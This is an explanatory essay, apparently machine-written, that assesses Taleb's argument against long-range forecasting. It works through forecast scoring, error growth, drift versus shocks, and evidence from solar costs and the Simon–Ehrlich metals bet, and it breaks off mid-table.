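# Taleb's argument that forecasters who cannot predict next year cannot foresee decades, and how far it holds

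## What Taleb said, and how forecasts are judged

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a Lebanese-American writer on probability and former derivatives trader, published *The Black Swan* in 2007. The book is about rare events that have enormous effects and that hardly anyone expected. In the prologue, Taleb also attacks long-range forecasting, the practice of predicting quantities or events many years ahead. Governments and companies do this constantly because they must decide now how much money to put into pension systems and oil fields that last for decades.

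Taleb (2007) criticizes long-range forecasters in one sentence of the Prologue to *The Black Swan*, under the heading "Experts and 'Empty Suits'". He writes that we produce thirty-year projections of oil prices and social security deficits (shortfalls in the public pension system) without realizing that "we cannot even predict these for next summer". The sentence illustrates an argument he has just made about Black Swans, which are events that lie outside what past experience would lead people to expect, that have an extreme impact, and that people explain afterwards as though they could have seen them coming. His examples include the events of 1914, the end of the Soviet bloc, the spread of the Internet and the market crash of 1987. He argues that such events make up a large share of history and that nobody can predict them, so nobody can predict the course of history either.

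Taleb calls the accumulated errors in political and economic forecasts "monstrous", but he is less surprised by their size than by our unawareness of them. An analyst who published a thirty-year oil price and added that it might be wrong by a factor of five would escape much of this criticism. In the book's *Glossary* (2007), Taleb uses the term "scandal of prediction" for a poor forecasting record combined with a lot of commentary and no awareness of how poor the record is. He also criticises the forecasters themselves. In the same glossary, he uses the term "empty-suit problem" for professionals who pass for experts although their results are no better than anyone else's, and he lists academic economists, political analysts, statisticians and chief executives among them.

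In the prologue Taleb appeals to "the empirical record" but gives no error figures for oil or pensions. In *Few and Far Between*, an excerpt published in the same month as the book, he describes what he is writing as an essay, "an impulsive meditation, not science reporting". His remark about next summer therefore still needs checking against dated forecasts with known outcomes. If Taleb is right, people should stop relying on projections and arrange their affairs so that surprises do them little harm, or even some good.

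### Taleb and Tetlock

Taleb traded derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, for about twenty years before becoming a professor of risk engineering at New York University. He has since retired from that post. As an investor he favoured positions that pay off hugely in a crash and do little for long stretches otherwise, which may help explain why he cares more about one extreme year than about twenty ordinary ones.

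Taleb has debated forecasting mainly with Philip Tetlock, a political psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania. Tetlock asks people for predictions precise enough to check, then scores them once the outcomes are known. Between 1984 and 2003 he collected roughly 28,000 predictions from 284 experts, including officials, professors and journalists. From 2011 he and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the Good Judgment Project, which won a four-year forecasting tournament set up by an American intelligence research agency. The project popularized the word "superforecaster", meaning a person who ranked near the top of such tournaments, usually on questions that resolved within about a year.

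Taleb and Tetlock wrote a paper together in 2013, *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*. It distinguishes answering a yes-or-no question from bearing a loss whose size can vary enormously, as it does where the distribution has fat tails (where rare, huge values account for much of the total). Their collaboration later collapsed, but Tetlock's scoring methods are the obvious way to test Taleb's claim, and explaining them requires a few terms.

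### Horizon and benchmark

The horizon of a forecast is the time between making it and the date it is about. In April 2007, when *The Black Swan* appeared, a forecast of the oil price in July 2007 had a horizon of three months, and a forecast of the price in April 2037 had a horizon of thirty years. Nobody can score a thirty-year forecast until thirty years have passed, so there is far less evidence about long horizons than about short ones.

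Even once the outcome is known, the size of the error is not enough to judge a forecast. Suppose oil costs $60 a barrel, a forecaster expects $75 in a year, and the price turns out to be $66. The forecaster was wrong by $9. Someone who predicted "no change" would have been wrong by $6, without any knowledge of oil. "No change" is a benchmark, a simple rule that a forecaster has to beat to show skill. Another common benchmark is "the trend continues". It is the tougher test for anything that grows steadily, such as a country's population, because beating "no change" takes no talent in those cases.

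Weather forecasters have worked with this idea for a long time. The World Meteorological Organization's *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research* defines skill as accuracy relative to a reference forecast, usually an unskilled one such as random chance, no change or the long-run average. Its guide works through an invented year of daily rain forecasts in which the forecaster is right on 304 days out of 365, or 83%. Rain fell on only 105 days that year, so a person who said "no rain" every day would have been right 71% of the time. The guide also mentions forecasts of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which are highly accurate but of little use.

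Taleb's claim that we cannot predict can mean either that forecasters make large errors or that they do no better than a benchmark. A forecaster may make large errors and still beat every simple rule available, or make tiny errors only because the year was calm.

### Base rate and reference class

For events, as opposed to quantities, the natural benchmark is the base rate, which is how often the event has happened in a class of similar cases, called the reference class. For floods, the reference class is the past years at a measuring station on a river. The US Geological Survey (USGS) explains in *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row* that hydrologists take each year's highest flow at the station and use the whole series to estimate the chance that next year's highest flow will reach a given level. The "100-year flood" is the level with a 1% chance of being reached or passed in any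 one year.

A base rate of this kind gives no information about timing. In 98 years of records for the Embarras River in Illinois, floods of the ten-year size came 4 to 28 years apart, with an average gap of about ten years. A hydrologist there could be right about the frequency and still have no idea whether next spring would bring such a flood.

The weak point is the choice of reference class. If a town has paved over half the land that drains into a river, the years before the paving may no longer count as similar cases. USGS warns that new reservoirs and long-term climate patterns can also change the size of a 100-year flood. River stations at least provide a long record to work from. For wars or new technologies, two sensible people can pick different reference classes and get very different base rates, and no formula will show which of them chose well.

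### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If it rains on about 30 of the 100 days for which a forecaster gave a 30% chance of rain, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. A single forecast cannot show this, because events with a 30% chance sometimes happen.

Good calibration is also cheap. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning has perfect calibration in the long run and tells the residents nothing about whether to take an umbrella today. So a useful score has to reward forecasters for separating the wet days from the dry ones as well. The usual choice goes back to Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. For one yes-or-no question the Brier score is

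(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and the score for a set of forecasts is the average over all of them.

| Stated probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |

Squaring the errors penalizes confident mistakes heavily. One wrong forecast made at 90% adds more to the total penalty than eighty correct forecasts made at 90%.

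Published scores come on two scales, which causes confusion. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added up the squared gaps for "rain" and for "no rain", so his scores ran from 0 to 2. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site that grew out of Tetlock's project, still uses that version, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. A 70% forecast of something that happens scores 0.18 there. Halving such a score converts it to the 0-to-1 scale.

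The main attraction of the Brier score is that a forecaster cannot improve it by shading the truth. Say that the forecaster privately believes the chance is q and announces p. The score to expect is then

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster cannot change the second term on the right, and the first is smallest when p equals q, that is, when the forecaster reports their honest belief. Many scores that look just as reasonable lack this property, as Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds of the Forecasting Research Institute point out in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*. One example is the unsquared gap between p and o. A forecaster who believes in a 70% chance can expect a gap of 0.42 by saying 70% but only 0.30 by saying 100%, so that score would push forecasters into false certainty. With the squared gap, the same forecaster can expect 0.21 for saying 70% and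 0.30 for saying 100%.

Brier gave the example of ten actual rain forecasts, during which it rained three times. On the 0-to-1 scale, they scored about 0.1. A forecaster with no ability to tell one day from another could have done no better than to say "30%" every time, for a score of 0.21. Nobody would know that 30% figure in advance, but someone who relied on a long-run base rate of, say, 20% would have scored 0.22. The gap between 0.1 and 0.22 is evidence of skill, though very weak evidence because there were only ten forecasts. In a series of 85 forecasts, Brier found that the forecast probabilities were related to actual rain but that the forecaster needed to adjust his scale, which is a calibration problem.

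Brier scores do little to separate good forecasters from bad ones when events are rare. If something has a 1% chance each time, a person who always says "impossible" will have an average score of 0.01, and a person who correctly says "1%" will average 0.0099. Both scores look excellent, and it would take a very large number of cases to tell the two people apart. A low Brier score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score from always forecasting the base rate.

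### From a yearly chance to a chance over decades

Long-range questions about events usually ask whether something will happen at least once by a certain date. This is the cumulative risk, and it follows from the yearly chance by a short calculation. Let f be the chance that the event happens in any one year. The chance that a given year passes without it is 1 − f. If the years are independent of one another and f stays constant, the chance that T years in a row pass without it is (1 − f) multiplied by itself T times. The chance of at least one occurrence is whatever remains:

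1 − (1 − f)^T

A flood with a 1% chance each year has a 26% chance of happening at least once during a thirty-year mortgage, the figure USGS gives for a house on the edge of the 100-year floodplain. Over a century the chance is 63.4%. This is less than the 100% that adding up the yearly chances would give, because some centuries have two or more such floods and about 37% have none.

Both conditions can fail. If floods cluster in wet decades, more centuries have several floods and more have none for the same average frequency, so the chance of at least one is lower than the formula gives. An error in f matters more. A true yearly chance of 0.5% would make the risk over a century 39%, and a yearly chance of 2% would make it 87%. It is nearly impossible to distinguish these three rates using a few decades of records, and the difference between them is barely noticeable over one year.

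Still, under the formula, a forecaster who has no idea whether the flood will come next year can make a sensible estimate for the next hundred years. Taleb's sentence seems to rule this out, but that depends on whether he is complaining about the quantities themselves, the people who forecast them or the error ranges those people leave out. On each reading, the question is whether failure at one year counts against forecasts at ten or thirty.

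## Taleb's case against long-range forecasts

Taleb's remark about next summer can support three claims, and a reader can accept any one of them while doubting the other two. The first is that if nobody can predict an oil price or a pension deficit a year ahead, nobody can predict it decades ahead. The second is that people whose forecasts fail when others can check them should not be trusted on forecasts that nobody can check yet. The third is that forecasters publish long-range figures without honest error ranges.

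Taleb gives several separate reasons to distrust long-range forecasts, and some apply much more widely than others. He argues for all of them in part two of *The Black Swan*, "We Just Can't Predict". He returned to the subject in *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability* (2009), written with Spyros Makridakis, who had spent years running forecasting competitions. In his 2011 *Report on the Effectiveness and Possible Side Effects* of the Office of Financial Research, he argued before the US Congress against that new government body, which was meant to spot dangers to the financial system.

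### Errors that grow with the horizon

Taleb advises anyone who has to listen to a forecast to remember that its accuracy "degrades rapidly as you extend it through time". The simplest reason is arithmetic. Suppose that a random shock of typical size s (its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread) hits a quantity every year, that the shocks are independent of one another, and that none of them wears off. Some will cancel out, so the error after h years is smaller than h times s. With independent shocks, the squares add up. The squared error after h years is hs², and the typical error is its square root:

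s√h

The error is therefore twice as large after four years as after one, five times as large after 25 years, and about five and a half times as large after 30.

Taleb writes that an official told him that in January 2004 his department was forecasting an oil price of $27 a barrel for twenty-five years later. If oil typically moves by about a quarter in a year, the typical error over 25 years, measured in logarithms, is √25 × 0.25 = 1.25, or a factor of about 3.5. The department could have published a range from about $8 to $94, with $27 in the middle, and the price would still have had roughly one chance in three of ending up outside it. According to the official, the price doubled within six months and the department raised its forecast to $54. The dates in this second-hand story look wrong, because oil rose much less than that in the first half of 2004, but Taleb's mockery of replacing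 one bare number with another does not depend on them.

A mistaken growth rate does more damage in the long run. A forecaster who expects 2% growth a year when the true rate is 3% is wrong by one point after a year and by about thirty points after thirty years, or more with compounding. If d is the mistake in the yearly rate, the error after h years is

d × h

Yearly shocks cause most of the forecast error at first, but the error from a wrong growth rate catches up after h = (s/d)² years, where s is the typical size of the shocks and d is the error in the rate. With shocks of five points a year and a rate that is wrong by one point, that takes 25 years. Such a mistake is very hard to notice in time, because averaging 25 years of records with shocks of that size gives the growth rate only to within about 5/√25, or one point.

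As a real example, Makridakis and Taleb calculated the average daily change in the Dow Jones index of American shares for each decade since 1900. The first decade's average would have been an excellent forecast for the second, but the method fails after that. By their figures, $10,000 invested in the index at the start of 1930 would have grown to $10,334 by the end of 1939, while the same sum invested at the start of 1990 would have reached $44,307 by the end of 1999.

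They also drew on Makridakis's competitions, in which researchers tested rival forecasting methods on 4,004 series of past data, mostly from business and economics, and compared the forecasts with what came next. The average errors, in percent, were as follows.

| Method | 1 period ahead | 6 periods ahead | 18 periods ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 11.7 | 18.9 | 24.6 |
| No change, adjusted for the season | 10.2 | 16.9 | 22.1 |
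| Average of recent values | 9.3 | 16.1 | 21.1 |
| Recent trend, gradually flattened | 8.7 | 15.0 | 19.2 |
| Box–Jenkins, a complex statistical method | 9.2 | 14.9 | 19.8 |

Errors about double between the first period and the eighteenth, and Makridakis and Taleb add that uncertainty grows with the horizon faster than theory predicts. They rightly emphasize the last row, where the complex method does no better overall than a simple one. Forecasts that extended the recent trend without flattening it did considerably worse than those that flattened it, which is a reason to be wary of straight-line projections thirty years ahead.

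The same table counts against the view that nobody can predict, because every method in it beats "no change" at every horizon shown. The flattened trend has an average error of 13.6% over all eighteen periods, against 17.9% for "no change". But the table has little bearing on forecasts decades ahead, because only the monthly series in these competitions ran to eighteen periods, which is a year and a half, and the yearly series stopped at six years.

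### Billiard balls

In some systems, errors grow much faster than they would by simply adding up. Taleb's example is a calculation by the physicist Michael Berry, which Anecdote's *The billiard ball example* (2007) traces to Berry's 1978 paper *Regular and Irregular Motion*. A player who knows the state of the ball, the resistance of the table and the force of the shot can easily predict the first impact. The second requires more careful measurement. The ninth requires accounting for the gravitational pull of a person standing next to the table. The fifty-sixth requires including every elementary particle in the universe, even an electron ten billion light-years away. Berry's calculation concerns the uncertainty that remains for a perfect player, whereas beginners miss shots mainly through lack of practice, as Gizmodo's *The physical limit of trick shots in billiards* notes.

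This happens because the balls are round. A tiny difference in where two balls touch causes a larger difference in the direction they take, and so in where they touch the next ball. Suppose that each collision multiplies the error in the angle by ten. An initial error of a millionth of a degree then grows to ten degrees after seven collisions. A player who measures a thousand times more precisely can predict only three more collisions, and no instrument can extend the forecast indefinitely.

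Taleb credits the French mathematician Henri Poincaré with discovering this kind of limit while studying how three bodies move under one another's gravity. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz encountered it again in the 1960s, when he reran a computer simulation of the weather with slightly rounded inputs and got very different results.

The argument is sound for billiard balls and daily weather, but it is only an analogy for an economy. The errors in the competition table about double over eighteen periods, which is far slower than growing tenfold at each step. Even where small errors multiply, they eventually stop growing. After fifty-six collisions, the player has no idea where the ball is, but it is still on the table and about equally likely to be in either half.

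In Makridakis and Taleb's own weather example, forecast error grows quickly for a few days and then hardly grows at all. By their account, meteorologists can beat the assumption that tomorrow will be like today for up to three days ahead. For the temperature in Paris on 1 January 2013, they give 3.9°C as the best forecast, which is the average of the previous 108 New Year's Days. That average had missed individual years by up to 13 degrees, but the same method would have done about as well for 1 January 2043, apart from any long-term warming. Taleb similarly reports that Poincaré thought people could still discuss some properties of such systems even though they could not compute the details.

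### Rare shocks

The argument about rare shocks is closest to the book's theme. In part two Taleb applies the point of the prologue, *On the Plumage of Birds*, that nobody can foresee the outliers that shape history, to forecasting records. He argues that the size of a forecaster's accumulated errors matters more than how often the forecaster is right, and that a few big surprises cause most of the total error. Someone who missed the fall in American interest rates from 6% to 1% in the early 2000s could not make up for that error with any number of good forecasts in quiet years.

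Taleb gives an example from a bank where he worked. In the summer of 1998 five managers met in Barcelona, Hong Kong and other cities to write a five-year plan. Then Russia defaulted on its debts, which was not in the previous plan. A month after they had sketched the new one, none of the five still worked there. In an older example, four members of the US cabinet signed a forecast in 1970 that the price of foreign oil might well fall by 1980 and would not rise substantially, but it rose tenfold.

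Rare events have more time to happen over a longer forecast horizon. If a shock big enough to ruin a forecast has a 5% chance of occurring each year, the chance of at least one in thirty years is 79%. A forecaster who leaves out such shocks will probably be right next year but wrong over thirty years. This argument is better than the one about next summer and doesn't depend on it, because even a perfect one-year record would be very weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy over thirty years.

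Taleb goes further in his testimony to Congress, arguing that nobody can measure the chance of the rarest financial events because there are few or no past cases to count. Even with the right model, he says, a tiny error in one input can make an extreme event look nearly a trillion times less likely than it is. The Dow Jones does have fat tails, meaning that extremes occur far more often than the standard bell curve predicts. Makridakis and Taleb counted 184 days between 1900 and 2007 on which the index moved by more than four standard deviations, while the bell curve predicts about two such days.

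A rare shock matters more to a thirty-year forecast if its effects last. Taleb's list of Black Swans includes the stock market crash of 1987, and he adds that the recovery was even more unexpected. The Dow Jones passed its earlier peak within two years. The crash would have made a forecast of the index's level for 1988 badly wrong, but a forecast for 2007 would hardly have needed to account for it. The First World War, another of his examples, had lasting effects by contrast.

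### Inventions nobody has made yet

Taleb takes another argument from Karl Popper, the Austrian-British philosopher of science. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper attacks the belief that scholars can discover laws or patterns in history and use them to predict its course. He reasons that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and that no scientific method can predict that growth, so nobody can predict the future course of history.

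Taleb argues that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge. He imagines a Stone Age planner writing a report on the future for the tribe's chief. A report that leaves out the wheel will miss nearly everything important, but a planner who can describe the wheel already knows how to build one, so its invention is no longer in the future. Taleb connects this with a statistical rule called the law of iterated expectations. In the form he uses, a person who expects to expect something at a later date already expects it now.

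Popper claimed to have refuted the prediction of developments only insofar as they are "influenced by the growth of our knowledge". He left room for predictions that certain things will happen under certain conditions. Vaden Masrani quotes the passage in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, an essay against the view that the far future should weigh heavily in today's moral decisions.

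Popper's argument affects the two halves of Taleb's sentence differently, because it is a serious objection to a thirty-year forecast of the oil price but a modest one to a thirty-year forecast of the number of pensioners. Most of the people who will draw an American pension in thirty years are already adults, and discoveries can change their number only by lengthening or shortening lives. Oil is much more exposed, since a new way of drilling can transform supply and a better battery can transform demand, and a forecaster in 2007 could not have described either in detail.

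Even for inventions, the argument rules out less than Taleb suggests. The planner cannot describe the wheel in advance, but might still estimate the chance that somebody will invent it. Suppose a physicist thinks there is a 30% chance that someone will find a material that conducts electricity without resistance at room temperature within twenty years. She expects that, after twenty years, there is a 30% chance she will be certain it was found and a 70% chance she will be certain it was not. Her average future belief is therefore 30%, the same as her current belief, which satisfies the law of iterated expectations without her knowing how to make the material. Such estimates may still be inaccurate, and Taleb's examples are not encouraging. After the first moon landing, the airline Pan Am took bookings for trips to the moon, but it went out of business before it could fly anyone there.

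Masrani's essay grew out of an argument with Max Daniel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who pointed out that astronomers and climate scientists make successful long-range predictions. Masrani replied that they rely on universal physical laws, while people who forecast the future of society have only trends, and trends stop. This is a good reason to distrust simple extrapolation, but a weaker reason to give up on forecasting, because a forecaster can estimate how likely a trend is to stop. Climate projections depend on how much fuel people will burn as well as on physical laws, so scientists calculate the warming that would follow from several assumptions about fuel use, which is the kind of conditional prediction that Popper allowed.

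### Missing error ranges

Taleb complains that companies and governments publish projections without saying how far off they might be, and this is the easiest of his complaints to act on. He compares relying on such a number with wading across a river because it is four feet deep on average. Someone packing for a trip needs different clothes if the forecast is 70°F give or take five degrees than if it is 70°F give or take forty. He thinks the range should influence the decision far more than the number in the middle.

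People also tend to give ranges that are too narrow. Taleb describes an experiment in which Albert and Raiffa asked people for ranges that they were 98% sure contained the right answer. About 2% of the answers should have fallen outside the ranges, but close to 45% did. The first people they tested were Harvard business students. Taleb tried something similar with sixty people at a workshop in London, asking them for a range for the number of books in the novelist Umberto Eco's library. The answer was 30,000, and none of their ranges included it.

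Ignoring uncertainty can also make the central estimate wrong. In *Where Most Economic Models Fragilize and Blow People Up*, a technical appendix to one of his later books, Taleb describes a government that expects unemployment to average 9% over three years and therefore forecasts a deficit of 200 billion. Unemployment has typically varied by about one percentage point over such a period. Suppose, for illustration, that the deficit would be 100 billion at 8% unemployment and 500 billion at 10%, because a weak economy costs the government more than a strong one saves it. If 8% and 10% are equally likely, the average deficit is 300 billion, which is 100 billion more than the government forecast, even though its average for unemployment was right.

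Taleb is not sure that anyone can calculate a range to publish with a forecast. Makridakis and Taleb say that outside games of chance nobody can reliably assess the uncertainty around most forecasts. Errors tend to cluster, their typical size changes from one decade to the next, events that nobody considered can occur, and nobody can observe a probability directly to check it. In his testimony to Congress, Taleb adds that numbers influence even people who know the numbers are worthless, which means a bad forecast may do harm even with a warning attached. He cites an experiment in which German judges rolled dice before sentencing and gave sentences 50% longer after a high roll.

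Taleb blames forecasters for omitting something he thinks they often cannot work out. He gets around this by planning for the worst case. That is good advice for a retiree, who can move savings out of shares. It helps less with a public pension system, because the government has to set a contribution rate this year, and to do that it needs some central estimate of what pensions will cost in thirty years.

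### What Taleb exempts

Taleb thinks some things can be predicted. In his Slate Star Codex review of *The Black Swan*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander quotes Taleb complaining that critics attack the idea that "it is all random" when he had written "largely random". Taleb tells readers to keep making forecasts for their picnics but to avoid the government's social security forecasts for 2040.

Makridakis and Taleb use sunrise tables as their example of a reliable long-range forecast. A cheap watch can hold the times of sunrise and sunset up to 2099, and in 2009 they could say that the sun would rise over Greece at 5:41 on 23 April 2013. Simple physical laws govern the earth's movement, the errors are tiny, and nothing people do can disturb that movement. They make a smaller concession about yes-or-no questions such as whether it will rain tomorrow, concluding that people can estimate the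 uncertainty reliably in such cases. In Amsterdam it rained on almost exactly half of the 13,648 days from 1971 to May 2008. Someone who always expected the next day to be like the current one would have been right 69% of the time, and the errors followed the theoretical pattern closely.

Of the things Taleb exempts from his argument, life expectancy matters most for pensions. He compares a newborn girl, expected to live 79 years according to insurance tables, with a project expected to take 79 days.

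| Age in years, or days since the project began | Years the woman can still expect | Days the project can still expect to take |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79 | 79 |
| 79 | 10 | 25 |
| 90 | 4.7 | 58 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 89 |
| 119 | 0.75 | 149 |
| 600 | – | 1,590 |

The older a person gets, the less time they can expect to have left, but the later a project runs, the more extra time it is likely to need, because the delay is evidence of a serious problem. Taleb places lifespans and heights in what he calls Mediocristan, where no single case can change the total much. Late projects, wars and prices belong to Extremistan, where one case can outweigh all the others. The Sydney Opera House, for example, was due to open in 1963 at a cost of 7 million Australian dollars. It opened ten years late and cost about 104 million.

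The project figures are probably illustrative rather than measured. Spencer Wright, in *The Character of Prediction Errors*, looked for their source and found no sign that Taleb had surveyed any late projects. The figures also lie almost exactly on a straight line, as they would if they came from a formula, with each extra day of delay adding about three days to the expected wait. Real projects may well behave this way, but Taleb chose the size of the effect.

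In an interview with Joseph Walker, *Meditations on Extremistan*, Taleb explained how he decides what to exempt. A long quiet period does not prove that a quantity is safe, because quiet periods also occur in Extremistan. People can rule out huge deviations only if they know what in the process prevents them. Biology prevents anyone from being five kilometres tall, but nothing physical limits a price. The test is sensible, but in his own example the oil price fails it and a pension deficit passes only in part. The deficit depends heavily on how long people live, but also on wages, births and what legislators decide.

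### What failure at one year proves

Failure to predict one year ahead supports the claim about quantities only if three other conditions hold. Shocks must last, so that errors accumulate. Nothing steady, such as a strong drift (the average change per year beneath the ups and downs), can outweigh those errors. And the user must need more precision than the forecast can offer.

The first of these conditions is enough to show that the inference fails on its own. Let r be the fraction of each year's shock that survives into the following year. The squared error after h years is then

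s²(1 + r² + r⁴ + … + r²⁽ʰ⁻¹⁾)

If r is 1, every shock is permanent and the formula gives hs², as before. The error after thirty years is then 5.5 times the error after one. If r is 0, as with a farm where a wet summer ruins one harvest and leaves the next untouched, the error after thirty years is the same as after one. If r is 0.5, half of each shock carries over to the next year, and the error never exceeds about 1.15 times the one-year error. The one-year error is s in all three cases, so a forecaster's failure to predict next year does not show which case applies.

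For oil, Taleb's other arguments provide much of the missing support. Price shocks can last for years, no physical limit caps the price, and inventions can change the market completely. A precise thirty-year forecast of the oil price therefore looks hopeless, even if people could forecast next summer's price quite well.

Taleb's case for distrusting long-range forecasters assumes that they do badly against a benchmark where others can check them, and that their long-range forecasts draw on the same skills. His evidence for the first assumption comes largely from finance. He cites a study of two thousand predictions by stock analysts, in which repeating the last figure would not have done markedly worse. The analysts' forecasts were also closer to one another than to the results, which suggests that they were copying each other. Whether the second assumption holds varies by profession. Taleb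 himself lists insurance analysts among the real experts, along with astronomers and livestock judges, and an actuary who projects pension costs may have no opinion about next month's share prices.

Taleb makes the best version of this argument in his testimony to Congress. Central banks had thousands of staff with doctorates and access to every kind of information, yet they missed the financial crisis of 2007–08. He asked the committee why it believed the next attempt would succeed. He says he is following the psychologist Daniel Kahneman by looking at how others have fared in similar situations. Taleb uses this base rate to predict that a new government office will fail to foresee crises, without giving a date or details. He evidently thinks some forecasts of this type are worth making.

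The claim about stated uncertainty requires the fewest assumptions. It would hold even if long-range forecasts were fairly accurate, as long as forecasters published single numbers or ranges that were too narrow, and other people relied on them. Anyone can check it by seeing whether an old projection included a range and whether the outcome fell within it.

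## Why some things are easier to predict over decades than over a year

In 2012 readers of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, argued over Taleb's sentence about next summer. One thought it was well known that short-term forecasts can be terribly inaccurate while long-term ones are extremely accurate. Another replied that chaos often makes long-term forecasts the less accurate ones, and gave the example of a weather simulation, which more than a few days ahead does worse than a person who knows only that it rains on 20% of days. This reader accepted that long-run averages are often easier to predict than short-run ones, especially where something pushes a quantity back when it strays, but doubted that oil prices or social security deficits behave like that. A third thought Taleb had picked bad examples, arguing that long-range projections of pension costs and oil should deserve at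 least as much confidence as short-range ones, because pension costs depend mostly on people who are already alive and economic theory gives oil a long-run trend.

The economist Julian Simon had defended long-range forecasts in much the same way eighteen years earlier, in *The Art of Forecasting* (Simon, 1994). He accepted that nobody can predict the short-run course of interest rates, exchange rates or share prices, but he thought many things were much easier to forecast for the long run. He offered to bet that any raw material would be cheaper in the future. He considered his advantage very slight over one year, but he was willing to give his opponent odds of 51 to 49 over five years and thought longer bets almost impossible to lose.

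Simon's confidence depends on there being a drift. Where there is one, the claim about quantities fails because the direction of change becomes easier to predict over longer periods, even though the forecast's absolute error grows.

### Drift against yearly shocks

Suppose a quantity drifts up by 2 points a year, and independent shocks of typical size 3 points hit it every year and never wear off. A forecaster who knows the drift expects a rise of 2 points next year, give or take 3, so the chance that the quantity will be higher in a year's time is only about 75%.

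After 25 years the expected rise is 50 points. The typical error has grown more slowly, from 3 points to 15. The quantity would have to fall more than three typical errors short of the forecast to end up below where it started, and the chance that it will be higher is above 99.9%. In general, if g is the drift, s is the size of the shocks and h is the number of years, the expected rise divided by the typical error is

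(g/s) × √h

The larger this ratio, the surer the direction, and it grows with the horizon whenever g is not zero.

Nobody is given the drift in advance, of course. A forecaster who estimates it from m years of data will typically get the yearly rate wrong by s/√m. With 50 years of data, that is 0.42 points a year, which adds up to 10.6 points over 25 years. The two sources of error combine as squares:

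s²(h + h²/m)

The typical error after 25 years is then about 18 points instead of 15.

| Years ahead | Expected rise | Typical error if the drift is known | Chance of a rise | Typical error if the drift comes from 50 years of data | Chance of a rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 75% | 3.0 | 75% |
| 5 | 10 | 6.7 | 93% | 7.0 | 92% |
| 10 | 20 | 9.5 | 98% | 10.4 | 97% |
| 25 | 50 | 15 | 99.96% | 18.4 | 99.7% |

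Taleb is right that forecast errors grow over longer periods, but his critics are right that the direction of change becomes easier to predict. Which of these matters depends on the decision. A finance minister can get a more reliable answer about whether pensions will cost more than they do now for 25 years ahead than for next year, but a forecast for 25 years ahead is much less likely to be within five points of the actual cost.

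The forecaster's advantage over a benchmark also grows with the horizon. In this example, a prediction of "no change" will typically be wrong by 3.6 points after one year, barely worse than the 3 points of the forecaster who knows the drift. After 25 years it will typically be wrong by 52 points, compared with 15 or 18.

This confidence has a limit, though. As the horizon grows, the error in the estimated drift comes to outweigh the shocks, and the ratio of expected rise to typical error levels off at (g/s) × √m, which depends only on how much evidence there was for the drift. With 50 years of data the limit is so high that it hardly matters, but with five years the chance of a rise never gets above about 93%, however far ahead the forecaster looks.

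### Solar panels

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, applied the same model to the cost of real technologies. They used the logarithm of cost, so a steady percentage fall becomes a straight line. Solar panels cost $256 per watt of capacity in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars, and $0.82 in 2013. Since 1980 their cost had fallen by about 10% a year, with typical yearly shocks of about 15%.

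These figures have the same ratio of drift to shocks as the example above, so a forecaster in 2013 had only about a 75% chance of being right that modules would be cheaper a year later. Farmer and Lafond estimated a roughly 5% chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. Their estimate would have been about 1% if they had treated the shocks as independent, but technologies tend to have runs of good or bad years, so the shocks cancel less.

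They had tested the method by hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past date what came next. They estimated each drift from only the five most recent yearly changes and made 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, for 53 technologies ranging from transistors to beer. The errors grew with the horizon roughly in line with the formula, after they allowed for runs of good and bad years. Costs fell slightly more slowly than forecast at the longest horizons, where they had the least data.

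The test favours the slow-trends reply because Farmer and Lafond kept only the 53 of 66 technologies whose costs had clearly fallen over the whole record. The 13 they dropped included crude oil, petrol, American maize and nuclear electricity. A forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies would later qualify, so the hindcasts are good evidence of how errors grow where a trend exists, but weaker evidence of how often an apparent trend will last.

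### Oil and metals

If the drift is zero, the ratio above is zero at every horizon. The chance that the quantity will be higher is 50% after one year and 50% after 25, while the typical error still grows from 3 points to 15. The direction becomes no easier to predict over a longer horizon, so the claim about quantities is correct in this case.

Fossil fuels appear to be close to this case. Farmer and Lafond report that the price of coal, after inflation, has moved up and down by a factor of about three over 150 years without any long-term trend, and that coal costs about what it did in 1890. They report much the same for oil and gas. The LessWrong reader who expected oil to have a trend was relying on Hotelling's rule, named after the American economist Harold Hotelling. The owner of an oil field can sell the oil now and earn interest on the money, or leave it in the ground. Owners will hold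 back oil only if they expect its price, minus the cost of extraction, to rise as fast as the interest rate, so in an efficient market that difference should rise at about that pace. Simon's theory, by contrast, was that growing knowledge makes every raw material cheaper. Because there are good arguments for both a rising and a falling price, neither trend is a strong basis for a thirty-year projection.

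In 1980 Simon bet money on his view against the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who expected growing populations to run short of resources. Ehrlich chose five metals (chrome, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten) and bet that their combined price after inflation would rise over ten years. It fell, and Simon won. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill?*, replayed the bet for every possible starting year between 1900 and 2007.

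| Length of bet | Number of periods | Share that Ehrlich would have won |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 98 | 61.2% |
| 25 years | 83 | 59.0% |

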